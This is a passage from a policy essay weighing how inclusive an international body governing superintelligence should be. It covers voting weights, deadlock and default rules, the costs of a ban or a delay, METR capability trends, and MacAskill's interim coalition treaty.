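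Surveys come closer to real international bodies, although they measure opinion rather than obedience. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) used an experiment to test whether people in four countries saw security, economic and climate bodies as more legitimate when they were democratic, expert or fair. These qualities mattered both in how a body decides and in what it achieves. A Stockholm University summary, *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations*, reports that this held for the Security Council and the IMF but not for the UN climate body, probably because people's existing beliefs about climate change shaped their answers. *Communication about authority and purpose* found that information about a body's procedures and performance changed people's views more than information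 about its powers and goals.

So a body governing AI would probably gain support by including more people and lose support if it got nothing done. None of these surveys shows whether a government would obey such a body because its citizens thought the body legitimate.

### Governments are not their people

All five arguments are about people, but governments hold the seats at the UN. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2025 report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls inclusiveness the cornerstone of a fair system centred on the UN. Chinese citizens can't vote out the government that would represent them at the UN.

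*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings by thousands of experts to classify governments. It counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, and finds that 74 per cent of the world's people, about 6 billion, live in the autocracies. Some 2.3 billion of them live in closed autocracies such as China. The other 3.8 billion or so live in countries such as India and Pakistan, which hold elections that fall short of democratic standards.

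Classifying India as an autocracy adds a lot to this total. Our World in Data, using the same classification, finds that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people account for most of the drop. If India counted as a democracy, the share of people under autocracy would be about 57 per cent, still a majority.

One vote per state also underrepresents people in populous countries. The 129 least populous UN members have under a tenth of the world's people but could pass a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. Giving governments votes in proportion to population would correct this but would give autocracies more power.

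| If governments cast the votes | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per country (179 countries) | 49% | 51% |
| Votes in proportion to population | 26% | 74% |

If votes were weighted by population, China's and India's governments alone would have about 35 per cent of them. Updating the weights as populations changed would also reward rapid population growth, while Forethought notes that fixed weights could eventually become very disproportionate.

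An autocrat's vote has some value to the people who live under him. The Chinese government and its citizens, for example, both have reason to stop a foreign project from gaining power over China. But the vote does nothing to protect citizens from their own government, and may even work against them if that government wants AI for surveillance and censorship.

A coalition of democracies doesn't fully escape this problem. For the first time in over 50 years, Nord and colleagues do not class the United States as a liberal democracy, because checks on the president have weakened. They still class it as a democracy and say its elections have remained stable. They also list Britain among the countries becoming less democratic. Both countries are founders in MacAskill's plan, and the United States would have most of the votes.

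A citizens' assembly would bypass governments by letting ordinary people, chosen by lottery, hear from experts and then decide. Organisers tried this with about 100 people from around the world before the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, but the assembly had no formal power. An assembly of 1,000 drawn to match the world's population would have about 178 Indians, 172 Chinese and 42 Americans. Tuvalu would have about a one in 800 chance of having a member, so small countries would lose their guaranteed place.

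About 280 members would come from closed autocracies. Their governments could stop them from attending, or punish them or their families for what they said. Secret ballots would help, but they can't protect members who speak in debate. Whoever wrote the questions and picked the experts would also have a lot of influence.

Still, an assembly chosen by lottery would represent people better than either way of counting governments' votes, especially on questions of value such as a superintelligence's basic instructions. It would be much less useful for inspections, because it could not make a government open its data centres. It could perhaps delay irreversible choices, but only if the United States and China first agreed to give it that power.

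## Do the costs outweigh what inclusion protects?

A say over advanced AI could protect people from domination, from other people's moral mistakes and from dangers they never agreed to face. It does little for them if the body that gives them that say can't make decisions. But a deadlock can be disastrous or welcome, depending on what happens while it lasts.

### When nothing passes

In the earlier example, ten states wanted safety rules with a strictness of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, with no rule in place unless they agreed on one. Suppose instead that they start with a complete ban on building superintelligence, a strictness of 100, and vote on whether to loosen it. Each state again accepts any rule at least as close to its preferred strictness as the default, which is now the ban. The state that wants 100 accepts no change, the state that wants 90 accepts anything down to 80, and the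 state that wants 60 accepts anything down to 20.

| Votes needed, out of ten | Strictest rule that can pass if the default is no rule | Loosest rule that can pass if the default is a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 100 (no change) |
| 9 | 40 | 80 |
| 8 | 60 | 60 |
| 7 | 80 | 40 |
| 6 | 100 | 20 |

Under unanimity, states that could agree on only a weak rule when starting with none can't loosen an existing ban at all. The default matters much less when six votes are enough. A rule of 55, the average of what the states want, would win eight votes against no rule and seven against a ban, so the states could adopt it from either starting point.

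A veto therefore helps whoever prefers what happens when no agreement is reached. If companies need the world's permission to build superintelligence, governments that want restraint can use a veto to withhold it. But vetoes help governments that want to race if restraining companies requires every government's consent. People who expect a universal body to stall while AI races ahead are assuming that restraint requires this consent, as it does today. The founders of a world body could try to change that.

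### A ban needs agreement too

Several proposals would make building superintelligence depend on agreement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, want a global ban that also covers the computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that they propose a treaty with no end date, although they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually.

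But governments would have to agree on the ban under today's default. In the ten-state example, a complete ban would win six votes against having no rule. The states that want 10, 20, 30 and 40 would vote against it, and if one of them were home to the leading AI companies, the others might have no way to make it comply. If the ban were written into a founding treaty, governments would still have to settle the hardest argument, only earlier. The American government, which rejects any global control of superintelligence, would have to change its position.

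A bad enough accident might change political sentiment. According to Forethought, MacAskill thinks it is worth working out the details of an international project now in case some event causes such a shift suddenly, and the same reasoning applies to a ban. But frightened governments may write a bad ban. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. An exemption for national security would push the work into military laboratories. Development could move to the least cooperative states. Chips and algorithms could keep improving while nobody trained large models, so that progress would jump dangerously when the pause ended.

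Bostrom also worries that a ban could become permanent by accident. A world body could keep putting off superintelligence, just as someone who dreads cold water may decide every day to swim tomorrow. This could happen even if its members were consistent. If most of them are neither old nor ill, they may reasonably prefer to wait a few decades, and by then their successors will have their own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, except where one actor or an international body controlled the timing. A veto would increase the risk, because one government could keep the ban after everyone else wanted to lift it. In the example, requiring nine votes instead of ten is enough to allow some loosening.

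### Two years of talks

Today's default makes slow talks harmful. The autonomous-weapons talks are due to run for another two years. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding text by the end of 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. If that length doubled about every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years, for example from one hour to eight working days.

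That multiple is very sensitive to the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 197 days over the full series. Two years of growth would be about 48-fold at the faster rate and 13-fold at the slower one. METR's previous set of tasks gave 165 days since 2023, which would mean 21-fold growth.

Independent analyses give other reasons for caution. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. It found that a tenfold increase from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A 64-fold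 rise could therefore be a larger or smaller advance depending on where it starts.

In early November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. It estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). At that rate, models would make nearly four years of progress at the old pace during a two-year negotiation. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that the abilities AI needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

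Naam, however, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because their tasks are tidier than real work. He reports that from June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would suggest. Both findings may be right, since METR's investigation used benchmark scores at Anthropic, while Naam relies mostly on OpenAI and Google data about everyday work.

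A 64-fold increase over two years of talks would mean negotiators may be writing rules for systems that no longer exist by the time they finish, but it wouldn't measure how much harm the delay does. Coalitions have this problem too. The landmine ban took 28 months to come into force, long enough for seven doublings at the four-month rate.

### What waiting costs

If a ban is already in force, slow talks delay superintelligence rather than the rules for it, and that delay might be worth a great deal. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the classic argument, which starts by estimating how much humanity loses by settling space later. If each of the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains ours, could support 10¹⁰ people, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost with every second of delay, which seems like a reason to hurry.

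But galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use their stars for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would waste 1 per cent of that time, which is as bad as a 1 per cent chance of losing all of it. Bostrom concludes that someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should accept a delay of over ten million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. By the same arithmetic, a five-year wait is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than one in 200 million.

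The argument gives possible future people as much weight as living ones, which many people reject. It also holds only if the wait makes superintelligence safer and eventually ends. Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, so a ban that nobody could ever lift might be one.

People alive today have more reason to hurry. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that with medicine from a superintelligence, everyone could have the same risk of dying as a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. Launching a superintelligence now, with a probability x of killing everyone, would then raise average life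 expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, if x is below 97 per cent. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Few people would accept a 97 per cent chance of death for a 3 per cent chance of a very long life, and Bostrom doesn't recommend it. His later models allow for people who value their first extra years most, and for waiting while researchers make AI safer. The table applies his simplest formula for the best waiting time.

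| Risk that AI kills everyone if launched today | Best wait if the risk falls by a tenth each year | Best wait if the risk halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Under these assumptions, about 2.5 per cent of existing people die in each year of delay, so slow safety progress may not be worth waiting for.

The answer changes greatly if the aim is to preserve humanity's long-term future. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) proposes waiting as long as each year's safety progress reduces the danger from AI by more than the year adds in other dangers. Suppose those other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. If the AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years, compared with eight months for people now alive. If the other dangers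 carry a 1 per cent yearly risk, the best wait is about eight years. Binder calls any such estimate very speculative, and was surprised by how easily a gamble of a few per cent could look rational. He also found that it is rational for selfish actors to take bigger gambles than humanity as a whole would want, which is a reason not to leave the launch date to a few leaders.

Delay also harms some people more than others. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. People in poor countries can expect to die sooner on average, even though their populations are younger. A coalition of nine rich democracies might therefore wait longer than many of the people it left out would choose. Nobody has asked those people whether they want an early launch, and they may not, since many care about their grandchildren or doubt that they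 would get the medicine.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, a statistician who writes about AI risk, calls Bostrom's whole approach accelerationism and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and it leaves out future generations altogether.

He advises moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, because safety research should advance fastest once researchers have the system to study. If he is right, a world body needs to be ready to order a pause of months or a few years at the right moment, rather than hold up development for decades. Governments can negotiate the rules while AI is still weaker, and nobody dies because of the time that takes, but they would have to finish before the dangerous systems arrived.

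### A comparison with invented numbers

Some arithmetic can show how the chance of deadlock, the cost of delay and the value of inclusion fit together. Every value here is invented. On a scale where losing everything is 0, suppose that an inclusive body that works is worth 1, a coalition of democracies is worth 0.8 and a deadlock under today's default is worth 0.5. Reaching the inclusive agreement takes five years longer than forming the coalition, and each year carries a 1 per cent risk of total loss. The chance of getting through all five is 0.99 to the power 5, or 0.951. If d is the chance of deadlock, inclusion scores:

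0.951 × (1 − d) + 0.5 × d

The 0.5 needs no reduction for the five years because it already allows for whatever goes wrong during a deadlock.

Inclusion scores 0.82 at a 30 per cent chance of deadlock, slightly better than the coalition, and 0.73 at 50 per cent, which is worse. The two score the same near 33 per cent. But if a safe ban holds while governments talk, a deadlock might be worth 0.9 and the delay might add no risk. Inclusion then scores 0.95 at a 50 per cent chance of deadlock, and beats the coalition even if deadlock is certain. This comparison is a little unfair to the coalition, because the ban would also keep its members from doing anything dangerous.

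Changing one assumption at a time, with everything else as in the first version, gives very different break-even points.

| Change | Chance of deadlock at which inclusion and the coalition break even |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Coalition worth 0.9 | 11% |
| Coalition worth 0.6 | 78% |
| Deadlock worth 0.2 | 20% |
| Deadlock worth 0.7 | 60% |
| No risk from delay | 40% |
| Yearly risk of 2% | 26% |
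| Coalition has a 30% chance of ending in deadlock itself | 53% |
| Coalition forms anyway if the inclusive talks fail | 79% |

The value of the coalition matters most, followed by what a deadlock leads to. The delay matters less, unless the yearly risk is above about 4.4 per cent, in which case the costs outweigh what inclusion protects even if deadlock is impossible.

Nobody can look up the inputs that matter. The 0.8 depends on what the coalition would do with its power and on how bad it is for most of humanity to have no vote. Someone who thinks being at another country's mercy is a serious wrong, however kind that country is, might choose 0.4. Forethought, which expects the gains from including everyone to be small, might choose 0.95. Under this scoring, a 20 per cent chance of extinction is also as bad as a certain but modest injustice, which few people would accept.

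The harm from deadlock and its likelihood are also linked. A comfortable default makes deadlock less harmful but more likely, because governments have less reason to compromise, as the EU showed when it rejected the Antalya text. The probability of deadlock can't be estimated from past cases either, because the Security Council, the WTO and the climate talks fail at different rates on different questions, and none of them has tried to decide who controls a superintelligence.

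### Shares instead of seats

Another way to reduce delay is to include people without waiting for a treaty. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that a UN-run project could compete, because international organisations are often slow, treaties take a long time and today's power-holders have little reason to agree. He suggests letting private companies build AGI while people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Foreign governments, including rivals, could vote as shareholders, and the host government would promise not to seize the companies.

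He uses the Gini coefficient to compare how evenly each model spreads ownership. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, and a project owned equally by all Americans, and by nobody else, scores 0.96. The same method gives about 0.91 for MacAskill's nine founders if their 760 million people owned everything equally, so open shareholding might do no better than a coalition on this measure.

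Selling shares to everyone would distribute votes by wealth, and the richest 1 per cent of people own almost half of the world's wealth. Bostrom says charities and governments could buy shares for the poor, and that the poor would have even less influence under a national project. In his purely illustrative example, founder shares carry 1,000 votes each. If those made up 1 per cent of all shares and the rest had one vote each, the founders would control 91 per cent of the votes, so selling shares to everyone need not give everyone much control. The US government, as host, could still block or shut down what the company builds, so most of the world would depend on its decisions as well as the company's.

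### A coalition now, everyone later

MacAskill would handle the trade-off by starting with a small coalition and settling the permanent arrangement later. His draft treaty is interim, with definitive arrangements due no later than five years after the development of AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. The coalition could therefore act before a universal body had agreed on its voting rules.

The draft makes it easy for the interim rulers to stay. Amending the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes. The United States, with 52 per cent, could block any amendment. The nine founders, with 67 per cent, could postpone the deadline on their own. In the early period, when the United States would hold more than two-thirds of the votes, it could delete the deadline by itself. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived and the five years had begun, but the draft doesn't say who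 would choose the experts.

Five years may also be too long. Forethought concedes that if the project had become an unofficial world government by then, it would give power back only if it chose to. Governments outside the coalition might have nothing left to bargain with when the talks began.

The UN Charter contains a similar promise. Smaller states that disliked the veto in 1945 won a clause that put a proposal for a conference to review the Charter on the General Assembly's agenda within ten years. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold the conference "at an appropriate time", but governments have never held it. Even if they did, all five permanent members would have to ratify any change before it took effect.

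MacAskill's draft has no rule for what happens if the deadline passes without a new agreement. If the interim arrangement continued, the United States would gain by stalling. If the treaty lapsed, the members could race one another, and half of the project's data centres would be on US territory. A better default would take something away from the interim rulers. For example, the American share of the votes could fall by three percentage points a year until a new treaty took effect. The United States would lose its majority after one year and its power to block major decisions after seven. The project could also lose permission to train more capable models.

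The treaty would have to stop the founders from changing these penalties on their own, and the United States would have to accept them at the start. It might, since it accepted a smaller share of the votes in Intelsat's permanent terms. But Intelsat's members could have launched their own satellites if the talks had gone badly. If the project had already disarmed its rivals, the interim rulers could ignore the deadline and the penalties.
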